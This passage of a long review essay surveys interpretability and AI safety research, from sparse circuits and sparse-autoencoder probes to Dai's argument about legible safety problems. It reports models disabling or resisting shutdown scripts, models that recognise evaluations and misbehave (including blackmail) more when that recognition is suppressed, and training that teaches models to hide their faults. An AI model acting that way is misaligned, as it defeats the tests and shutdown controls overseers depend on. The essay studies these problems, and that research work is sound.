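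They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. To isolate the circuit for a task, they gave an on-off switch to every node, a small unit such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. An optimiser searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%. They froze every other node at its average value over the whole training text. They also tried deleting only the circuit, and performance fell sharply.

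The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which closing quote the model predicts.

Another circuit helped the team predict a mistake. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The team reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model mistake a nested list for a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is the best evidence in the paper for Gao's hope that understanding carries over, though the dense models were also small.

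### Comparison with the 2022 circuit

Gao compares these circuits with the one that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes for the Mary and John sentences. Completing those sentences is called indirect object identification, because the model has to name the person who receives the drink.

| | Wang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, an existing dense model | New sparse models of Python code |
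| Typical circuit | 26 attention heads with 64 channels each | About half a dozen channels and neurons |
| Neurons outside the attention heads | Not explained | Included |
| Replacement for units outside the circuit | Average over similar sentences | Average over all training text |

The last row makes the newer test harder to pass. Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the averages still carried information about the grammar. They also kept the neurons between the attention layers. When they removed all of these neurons after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

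The 26 heads contain 1,664 channels, so the newer circuits are hundreds of times smaller by this count. But the tasks differ, and as Gao acknowledges, it is hard to compare a model trained to be simple with one that wasn't. It is better to compare the sparse models with dense models that predict Python about equally well. On the same tasks and with the same pruning method, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller.

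### Parts outside the chosen circuits

Gao concedes that randomly selected neurons or connections are generally "not nearly as interpretable" as those in the circuits. The team's choices also favoured easy cases. They wrote the tasks by hand, and they fully interpreted three circuits that they had picked for their apparent simplicity.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) randomly sampled nonzero weights from the neuron layers of sparse and dense models and removed them one at a time. A language model wrote a short rule for when each removal changed the predictions, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. In a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the weights passed the strictest test, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model. In another pair with matching architectures, 9.6% passed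 in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one.

Sparse training therefore makes a random weight much easier to describe, but most weights still have no short description that works. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models have one. Weights that matter more are easier to name in these models, but someone who studied only the nameable weights would still miss most of the important ones.

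The search for small circuits can also produce clear but wrong explanations. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, using tiny models trained on simple stories. But Drori also invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue "when leo went to the woods" with "is" and the same phrase about Rita with "when". Pruning found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary choice between "he" and "she". By deleting the right nodes, pruning had apparently built a circuit for something the model didn't do.

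In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences about two people of opposite genders. A circuit could then succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The original model was right on 81% of sentences about two people of the same gender, so it couldn't have been relying on the opposite-gender rule, but pruning often produced a circuit that did.

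Drori set the deleted nodes to zero and thinks that setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits. With averages, though, the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" had around 100 nodes. Drori also ranked nodes by how much removing them hurt the model, and found that the circuits left out many of the top 20. The missing nodes often looked uninterpretable. They may only keep the model's activity in its normal range, in which case leaving them out of an explanation does little harm, but Drori didn't establish this.

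Strict causal scrubbing ought to catch an invented circuit, because the swaps it makes would change the original model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't fully pass it. For some tasks, they could reduce every node to two values without losing much accuracy. But one node in the bracket circuit needs three values, to distinguish text outside a list, text in a flat list and text in a nested list. In early experiments, replacing irrelevant nodes with random values was much harder than replacing them with averages.

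Another obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. Instead, they tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's node for quote type and carried the change across the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type of quotation mark. A similar test with colons worked less well.

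### Building the names in

In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train new, interpretable models "a downside of our approach". For the company Guide Labs it is the whole strategy. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its model Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They began with the names, extracting hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merging them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then labelled over a trillion tokens of text and trained the model to pass its predictions through a layer of concepts just before the output. In outline, the score of a possible next token $y$ is

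$$s_y = \sum_k c_k w_{k,y} + r_y$$

Here $c_k$ is how active concept $k$ is, $w_{k,y}$ is how strongly that concept favours the token, and $r_y$ is the remainder that the concepts don't capture. Researchers can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a token, and change the model's behaviour by turning a concept up or down.

Madsen and colleagues measured the concept layer's effect on performance by training models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap reflects both the concept layer and less training, so the matched runs are better evidence of the layer's effect.

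This approach takes far less compute than weight sparsity, but it explains less. The sum covers only the last step and doesn't show how the earlier layers compute the concepts. A dangerous behaviour that matches none of the 33,000 names could also be in the remainder. Larger models route more of their predictions through the concepts on average, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a rare exception.

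### More detail than a person can hold

A commenter on Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought people could not fully understand AI models, because the world is very detailed, the models absorb much of that detail, and no person can keep it all in mind. Gao could set a weaker goal, that a person be able to answer any particular question about a model given plenty of time. But to be certain of the answer, that person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might overturn it, which again requires understanding the whole model.

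Researchers might then settle for good rough arguments instead of certainty. The commenter had become less hopeful about these too, because self-repair and attention heads that push against the right answer make such arguments hard to construct in practice. The commenter also saw little reason to call the work ambitious if rough arguments are enough, but still wanted people to pursue most of it, partly because it seems more likely to apply to very different future systems.

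People can check an explanation even if no one person understands all of it. Engineers already work this way on programs too large for one person to understand. A team could divide a model's explanation into thousands of parts, each simple enough for a person to read, and have a computer run the substitution tests on the whole. If structure that nobody had noticed mattered on the test texts, performance would drop. AI systems could also write many of the explanations. Another commenter expected such automation to help, and judged the research by where ten years of effort might lead.

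But this answer depends on the test texts. Since rare mechanisms barely affect an average, an explanation could omit a dangerous one and still get a nearly perfect score. Gao and colleagues suggest focusing on a narrow but important set of texts, such as ones involving deception or refusal. The circuits might still be very large. In a comment on Gao's forum post about the paper, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Researchers would also need to know in advance which texts make the model deceive.

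## The case for choosing what to study by practical tests

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind once shared Gao's aim of a complete account of how a network works, but in December 2025 it announced that it had changed course. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should pick a problem whose solution would make advanced AI safer, then judge every method by whether it helps with that problem. A method would get no credit just for producing clean-looking features.

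The team calls the chosen problem a North Star. One example is stopping models from acting differently when they recognise a test. Researchers can't try a solution on models that don't exist yet, so they need a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. In this example, the proxy task could be suppressing the behaviour in a current model that shows it. A proxy task is good enough if succeeding at it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star.

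They should then try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's chain of thought (the working it writes before an answer). The team thinks interpretability researchers, itself included, have a strong bias towards fancy techniques. In one of its projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the chain of thought suggested that the model was merely confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown did, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the model. The explanation may not cover other models, since the research group Palisade found some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

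The programme lets researchers explore freely for about two weeks, after which they look for an objective test of what they have found. They should be able to state the result without interpretability terms. A label such as "this latent represents test recognition" can suggest an experiment, but is weak evidence without one. "Steering with this vector makes the model blackmail people more often" is much better evidence.

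### A prediction about sparse autoencoders

The team learned some of this from its work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. At first it measured progress by reconstruction error for a given number of active latents. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalled learning little in the first half of 2024. An error of zero would have been wonderful, but nobody could say how useful a slightly lower error was. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

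Smith, Rajamanoharan and other members of Nanda's team explained in a 2025 report of negative results that average interpretability scores can be just as misleading. For example, if a layer's activity is a list of 3,000 numbers, an SAE could have 97,000 latents that each respond to one particular pair of words, plus 3,000 unreadable latents that alone reproduce the whole activity. About 97% of the latents would have excellent labels but contribute almost nothing to reproducing the activity. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

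Their main experiment put SAEs to practical use. They wanted a task that was objectively measurable, that other people cared about, and that might suit SAEs. They settled on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A dense probe uses every number in the activity $a$, while a sparse SAE probe uses only a small set $S$ of latents:

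$$p_{\text{dense}} = \sigma(w \cdot a + c) \qquad p_{\text{sparse}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in S} v_j h_j + c'\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the request is harmful, $h_j$ is how active latent $j$ is, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights $w$ and $v_j$ and the constants.

The researchers predicted that sparse probes would work better on unfamiliar requests. A dense probe has thousands of weights and can easily fit an accidental pattern in the training data, such as a difference in punctuation between the harmful and harmless examples. A sparse probe, restricted to a few readable concepts such as violence or danger, should have fewer ways to go wrong.

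They ran the test on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, with 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 similar prompts for checking, and 3,850 prompts from other sources. To make the test harder, they added jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model to comply) to harmful requests and turned harmful-looking texts into innocent requests, for instance by asking only for a word count. The prompts from other sources included kinds of jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the probes' training data.

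The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

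Reconstruction error caused part of the problem. When Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the original SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activity, its performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A test on familiar prompts alone would have missed nearly all of this loss. The researchers also suggested that harmful intent may not break down into a few simple concepts, or that the SAE may have learned the right concepts badly. Another possibility they raised is that accidental patterns have latents as clear as the meaningful ones, in which case readability would not help a probe tell them apart.

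The researchers had already found one such accidental pattern. In an early version of the data, only the harmless examples contained questions, so one of the best latents for separating the two classes responded to question marks. The researchers fixed the data, which presumably helped the dense probe too, so the final comparison somewhat understates what the SAE contributed. Simpler methods might have found the same flaw. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results without SAEs in searches for accidental patterns and poor data.

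Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAE probes in difficult conditions on many datasets. SAE probes occasionally did better, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that promising results had repeatedly misled them, until they looked hard for a strong simple method and the advantage vanished. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

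The DeepMind team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research and speculated that the field had over-invested in it, though it kept SAEs as a tool. In Nanda's summary, SAEs are good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but probes and steering vectors do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. This suggests a narrower use for legibility, since readable labels help people look for ideas but did not improve a classifier with a definite target in this test.

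### Whether the test was about SAEs

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. Marks had seen no strong reason to expect that they would. Even if an SAE split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts, a probe on a few of its latents might still generalise no better than a dense one. A fairer test would let people use their understanding, for example by removing latents that they recognise as irrelevant.

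Nanda replied that the decision was never based on this experiment alone, because SAEs had failed at several other tasks and had known defects, and their few successes seemed contrived or were cases of discovery. Nanda also thought the size of the gap was a bad sign, because either harmful intent wasn't a real concept in the model or the SAEs had failed to find it. Marks has the stronger argument about the single experiment, and Smith and colleagues themselves became less sure that even an ideal SAE should have won. The decision to move on is easier to defend, because a pattern of disappointing results is enough to justify it.

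A commenter on the report by Smith and colleagues argued that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the one people used to label the data. An SAE could then capture the model's concept exactly and still predict the labels less well than a probe trained on them. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. Smith and colleagues picked latents by how well they predicted the labels, regardless of the latents' names, but the labels still described a concept that people had named in advance.

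### A score of zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Google DeepMind's leading example of useful work comes from Anthropic. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with that model in 2025, describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something wrong, such as destroying evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But in more than 80% of its responses, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked like a test.

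Anthropic's researchers then used steering to suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test. They tried 14 directions, ten from an SAE and four from pairs of contrasting prompts. Every direction made the model's remarks about tests rarer. Misbehaviour rose to 8 or 9% with the most effective direction and stayed between 0 and 5% with most of the others. Ten random SAE directions of the same strength as the chosen SAE directions caused no misbehaviour, so the increase probably didn't come from general disruption. According to Google DeepMind, the best method was a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, which was also about the simplest.

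The arithmetic shows how little a clean score can mean. Let $q$ be the share of scenarios that the model recognises as tests, $m_t$ its rate of misbehaviour in those, and $m_r$ its rate when it takes a scenario to be real. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = q\,m_t + (1-q)\,m_r$$

People want to know $m_r$. Suppose the model recognises 95% of scenarios as tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 8% of the rest, which it believes are real. The measured rate is then 0.4%, and a run of 100 independent scenarios would show no misbehaviour about two-thirds of the time.

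The 8% from the steering experiment isn't the true value of $m_r$, however. The steering directions may have mixed test recognition with something closer to ethics, or steering may have made the model reason worse. The effect also depended on the scenarios. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few per cent in a set about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in a set about financial crimes. Even the worst result was below Sonnet 4's 11%. Anthropic concludes that test recognition accounts for only part of the improvement over earlier models. Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, because the model had also improved in situations it could easily have met in real use.

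Evaluators can't solve the problem by throwing out the responses that mention a test, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models. In each of them, a probe could tell test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of every model's responses to a set of honesty tests showed no sign of awareness. The probe's score for a prompt was only weakly correlated with whether the response mentioned a test, with correlations below 0.19, about what random directions gave. The probe is crude, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that the models recognised the tests without mentioning them, but a response that doesn't mention a test is still poor evidence that the model didn't recognise it.

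Sometimes the right response is to withhold a test's full results. Anthropic did this with one set of scenarios for a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes its explanation. The model's outputs often mentioned that it was in a test, and the scenarios were variants of just three stories, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations.

SAEs also contributed more to the Sonnet case than an account based on one simple vector suggests. Anthropic had used an SAE to compare an early version of the model with the final one on the 100 scenarios. Features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text" were among those whose activity had grown most. This was one of two findings that led Anthropic to make test recognition the main subject of the investigation.

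The researchers then selected four of the growing features for steering because their labels or examples suggested artificial situations. On those same scenarios, features labelled "word fragments and partial tokens" and "colons after JSON field names" had grown more than the one for machine-generated text, but the researchers did not select them. Choosing by label was sensible for a study of test recognition, but it leaves open whether the features with duller names had also changed how the model behaved. The random controls can't settle this, because random features needn't have grown during training.

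### Choosing problems by how easy they are to measure

Practical tests could reintroduce the bias, because a proxy task must be easy to measure. Researchers who no longer choose features by their labels may start to choose problems by whether they come with a score. One of Smith and colleagues' key criteria for a task was that it be objectively measurable. The Google DeepMind team is a clearer example. It considers it extremely important to detect deception in future models that may reason in lists of numbers nobody can read. But it doesn't know what these models will look like, so it finds the problem hard to study productively. When the available proxy tasks are this poor, it usually prefers to wait.

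Waiting can be the right decision, but it leaves an important problem with little attention because it is hard to measure. A commenter on the programme defended this by referring to the joke about the lost keys, arguing that it makes sense to look under the lamp post first because if the keys are there, you will find them faster. The advice is sound as long as people move on when the search fails, but they have little reason to do so while easily measured problems keep producing new results.

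The team itself warns about a related danger, Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A lie detector that reacts only to phrases like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss every strategic lie. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks, try different data, and replace any task that no longer tracks the North Star. These checks can expose a bad proxy for a problem somebody has chosen, but they can't identify a problem that everybody passed over because it had no proxy.

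A footnote in the programme shows that the team still prefers legible structure after its change of course. The team believes that networks contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It credits the field's successes to "the prominent, legible structure" and is willing to ignore the mess, or only put limits on how much it matters. Results on proxy tasks justify this for the behaviours that researchers have tested. To detect a danger that arose from the messy part, researchers would need a separate proxy task, and they would have to suspect the danger first.

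Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering work on Sonnet 4.5, uses objective tasks mainly to check a finding at the end and is wary of letting them guide the research. The project began when the team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it blackmail anyone. Mentions of tests are easy to count, and a team that had set out only to reduce them could have stopped there and missed the change in behaviour. The strongest example in the programme's favour therefore came from a looser way of working than the one it recommends. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

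### Pressure to move a number

yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), argues that the programme keeps two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for improving a chosen measure, and that the second will crowd out the first. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, but under this programme the results have to compete with simple methods that skip the effort. The projects that survive will be those that moved a number, whether or not anybody learned how the model works. The post backs this up with an argument about one method, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, and doesn't show that useful lines of research have died this way. The SAE episode is a partial counterexample, since the test that SAEs failed also taught the team something about what they are good for.

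Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, see the opposite problem in today's incentives. Interpretability papers can get published for a new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. In other parts of machine learning, a new method has to improve on an established benchmark, but interpretability has no such agreed signal of success. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough. The share is probably higher in the field at large, since actionability was the workshop's theme.

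Orgad and colleagues want researchers to name a problem and an audience at the start, compare their method with ordinary ones such as prompting, and test it on realistic models. These steps would make it harder to publish an appealing feature that does nothing. But benchmarks also draw researchers towards whatever they cover. And when the audience is regulators, Orgad and colleagues want results that are legible to non-experts, which is another reason to prefer problems that are easy to explain.

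The Google DeepMind team accepts that exploratory work has value even when it leads to no immediate action. The researcher David Bau defends such work more strongly, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. A commenter on DeepMind's programme asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical benefits of a theory before inventing it. The team agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity, though its members disagree about how large that part should be. They want fewer people doing this work than there are now, because they expect researchers to drift towards what they enjoy. They base this on their impression of the field, and say they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

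## The case for working on problems that are hard to explain

Google DeepMind's programme usually postpones a problem that has no good proxy task. Wei Dai (2025) argues almost the reverse in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, that the problems hardest to explain deserve the most attention. Dai means whole research problems, not parts of a model. Company leaders and government policymakers are the people who need to understand these problems, because they decide whether an AI is deployed.

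### How solving visible problems could do harm

Dai calls a problem legible if these decision-makers find it obvious or understandable. It is illegible if they find it obscure or have a blind spot for it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while a problem they understand appears unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it while a problem they don't understand is unsolved.
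3. Solving the problems they understand therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones.
4. Making an obscure problem understandable gives leaders a reason to wait, which is almost as good as solving it.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems, much like work that makes AI more capable, has low or even negative expected value for preventing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Dai also ranks explaining obscure problems above trying to solve them directly, because a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem its leaders don't recognise.

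A simple model shows what the argument needs. Let $C$ be the date when an AI is capable enough to deploy, $V$ the date when researchers solve the last visible problem, and $H$ the date when they solve the last obscure one. If leaders behave as Dai assumes, they deploy at

$$D = \max(C, V)$$

and the deployment is unsafe if $D$ comes before $H$. Suppose $C$ is 2030, $V$ is 2033 and $H$ is 2035. The company deploys in 2033, two years too early. If extra researchers bring $V$ forward to 2031, it deploys four years too early. If somebody instead convinces the leaders that the obscure problem is real, they wait until 2035. But if the AI were not capable enough until 2034, solving the visible problems in 2031 instead of 2033 would make no difference. Dai's third step holds only when visible problems are what is holding deployment back.

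Dai asked readers for earlier statements of this logic. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh had set out much of it two years before in *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023). They warned that work on alignment, the degree to which an AI acts as its developer intended, could create a false sense of security. For example, developers might train a model to refuse to give advice on using viruses as weapons without realising that it still gives advice on other pathogens. They also thought it may have been good for the world that Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, without using existing methods to make it less blatantly misaligned. The episode did little harm and made more people aware of the problem, while those methods might not have worked on more capable systems. Guest and colleagues still consider alignment work extremely valuable, provided that funders guard against such effects.

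### Two kinds of legibility and three obscure problems

Being legible to decision-makers is different from having a good label. An SAE latent for coffee is easy to name, but it gives an executive no reason to delay a release. Conversely, an executive can understand why a model shouldn't help terrorists even if nobody can find the units responsible.

Dai claims that problems obscure to leaders are also more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders, and therefore neglected. If so, the streetlight effect applies to whole research fields as well as to parts of a model, but Dai gives no data for this. A commenter pointed out that many technical safety researchers believe they already work on problems that executives haven't noticed, so they could accept Dai's advice without changing what they work on. The disagreement would then be about which problems leaders can already see and which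 ones they will notice by the time it matters.

Dai at first declined to give examples of obscure problems, expecting most readers to misunderstand or dismiss them. After many requests, Dai published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). One entry is AI manipulating people. It is easy to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone but much harder to measure whether it has helped them work out what is true, so trial and error favours persuasion. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that a defence may require solving metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress), which could take decades.

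Another entry concerns how power might affect human values. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai thinks human values may fail in a similar way. If AI gave people control over space colonies or vast virtual environments, that power might corrupt their values or reveal what their values had been all along. An AI that did exactly what its users asked wouldn't prevent this.

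The list also includes the philosophical competence of AI systems. If people rely on AI to do safety research, the AI will have to answer questions whose answers nobody knows how to test. Dai hopes that future AI advisers could explain the other obscure problems to leaders, but they would need this competence to do it well.

One reader thought most of the philosophical problems could wait until people had built a very capable AI, as long as it let them correct it. This is a good reason to postpone some entries on the list, but a weaker reason to postpone work on manipulation, since an AI could manipulate people into no longer wanting to correct it.

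### Leaders may deploy anyway

The most common reply to Dai was that leaders don't delay deployment even for problems they understand. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Others expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if it had a clearly demonstrated 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

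Dai answered that the argument can be restated to cover only the problems that do delay deployment. The restatement is sound, but it covers far less research. Dai's examples are a model that expresses a desire for human extinction or helps with terrorism on demand. Few companies would release a chatbot that did either, but many visible problems are much less embarrassing. The Grok case is also limited evidence, because leaders might be more careful with a system that could do far more damage.

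How likely leaders must be to wait depends on the stakes. Let $w$ be the chance that they would wait for a particular visible problem. If they would wait, solving it early raises the risk of catastrophe by $b$, because the obscure problems get less time. If they would deploy anyway, solving it lowers the risk by $a$, because the deployed AI has one fault fewer. On average, the work lowers the risk by

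$$(1-w)\,a - w\,b$$

which is positive when $w$ is below $a/(a+b)$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the work helps unless leaders are more likely than not to wait. If $a$ is three times $b$, it helps unless the chance that they wait is above 75%. Dai's conclusion therefore needs both leaders who wait and obscure problems that are dangerous compared with the visible ones.

Leaders may also understand a risk but accept it because others would suffer most of the harm. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. Suppose a company would gain 10 units from deploying an AI and lose 100 in a catastrophe, so it deploys once the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. Society would gain 20 but lose 10,000, so it should want the chance to be below 0.2%. Research that cuts the chance from 15% to 5% makes the AI safer but also leads the company to deploy it, which is worse for everybody else. Explaining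 the danger more clearly to the company wouldn't help, because it already knows the odds, but explaining it to a regulator who could refuse a licence might.

Economists have studied similar reactions to safety improvements in other fields. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) cites a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, which found that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell thought the effect was weak for AI in 2024, because safety concerns were barely limiting how capable developers made their systems. The effect could become stronger once a system has enormous potential benefits along with large risks.

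Even John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who shares many of Dai's concerns, distrusted the form of Dai's argument, which is that people should avoid an improvement because others will respond to it badly. Wentworth noted that the usual answer to such arguments is that good things are good. Dai replied that the case against making AI more capable also depends on how others respond. That is a fair defence of the form, but the argument still needs evidence about how others will respond, and Dai's post offers little.

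### Easier problems as steps towards harder ones

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a test case for the dispute. People rate a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce outputs that get high ratings. This reduces the faults people can see. A less legible problem is how to supervise an AI whose work people can't judge.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thinks it is difficult to make progress on harder problems until someone has implemented the basic solution. Several proposals for supervising stronger AI use the same techniques, and researchers learn more from watching a real system fail than from predicting how it would fail. Most audiences also aren't interested in a speculative flaw in a method that nobody has built. So work on a visible problem can make an obscure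 one understandable, which is what Dai wants.

Dai replies that researchers should ask whether any problems are even less legible than supervising stronger AI. How much RLHF helps depends on the problem. It makes it easier to produce realistic cases of models misleading the people who rate them, so it is a useful step towards studying manipulation. It is much less clear how RLHF would help anyone find out what great power does to human values.

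This work leaves less time for other problems by bringing powerful AI forward. Christiano guessed that their own work on RLHF and early language models had brought it forward by perhaps a few days. A critic in the comments thought the effect was far larger, because RLHF had made ChatGPT possible and ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano eventually estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen.

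They also disagreed about how much of that was due to RLHF. The critic thought earlier chatbots had struggled mainly because they said controversial things, and that RLHF fixed this. If so, RLHF is a small example of Dai's third step, in which solving a visible problem removes an obstacle to releasing a product. Christiano thought the earlier chatbots had struggled mostly because their underlying models were much weaker, and that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF. All these numbers are guesses, but Christiano also expects most of the useful safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so a week lost years earlier may matter less than a week lost near the end.

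### Training away the visible faults

Wentworth's main worry is that progress on visible problems can make obscure ones worse, whether or not it changes when anyone deploys. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) compares using RLHF to a software executive rewarding developers for reducing the error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors, but they also write software that fails without showing a message. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

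Suppose a model has 100 faults, and raters can see 80 of them. Training removes 70 of these and teaches the model to disguise the other 10. The model now has 30 faults, which is a large improvement, but the raters can't see any of them, so the people who would have investigated them have lost their main reason to look.

A commenter objected that Wentworth treats success and failure as the only options. Trial and error might partly work, the commenter argued, and RLHF might improve that process enough to avoid a catastrophe even if it hides some faults. Wentworth answered that companies would fix the visible faults anyway because customers complain about them, so safety researchers add nothing by fixing them. But this answer also weakens Dai's argument, because if companies would fix the same faults at about the same time, the researchers barely bring deployment forward.

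Christiano points out that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or use weak raters and have stronger ones check their judgements. This lets specialists keep studying the hidden faults, but leaders and the public mostly see the finished product. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* compares the result to a thermostat. Warning signs make people aware of the risk, which leads to more safety work. That work reduces the warning signs, and awareness falls again. Safety work settles at the level that looks adequate, which may be too low if an AI is only pretending to behave well. The cycle also stops working once AI systems can take over, because the next sign of inadequate safety could be a takeover.

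### Whether the important problems are the visible ones

Dai's critics suggested that legibility may be a fairly good guide to importance. If so, Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to fruitless ones. One critic suspected that many entries on any list of neglected problems would be neglected for good reason.

Another commenter argued that researchers make the most progress once a problem is legible, because they can then demonstrate it in a model and test solutions. Dai had assumed that legible and illegible problems were equally easy to make progress on. The commenter also doubted that fixing legible problems always speeds up deployment. For example, the commenter expected Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose move to Anthropic had made Dai uneasy, to improve the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave. In the commenter's view, a worse document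 wouldn't have delayed a release, so improving it makes the model safer without bringing deployment forward.

It is harder to test whether the legible research problems are also the important ones than to test this for the latents in a dictionary, which researchers can ablate. Researchers could instead take Dai's dated list, add well-known problems from the same month, have policymakers rate how understandable each problem is, and record which ones later cause harm. If the understandable problems caused most of the harm, the critics would have a good case. The test would miss any problem that appears only once AI is very powerful, and Dai's list includes several of those.

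### Evidence that moves people to act

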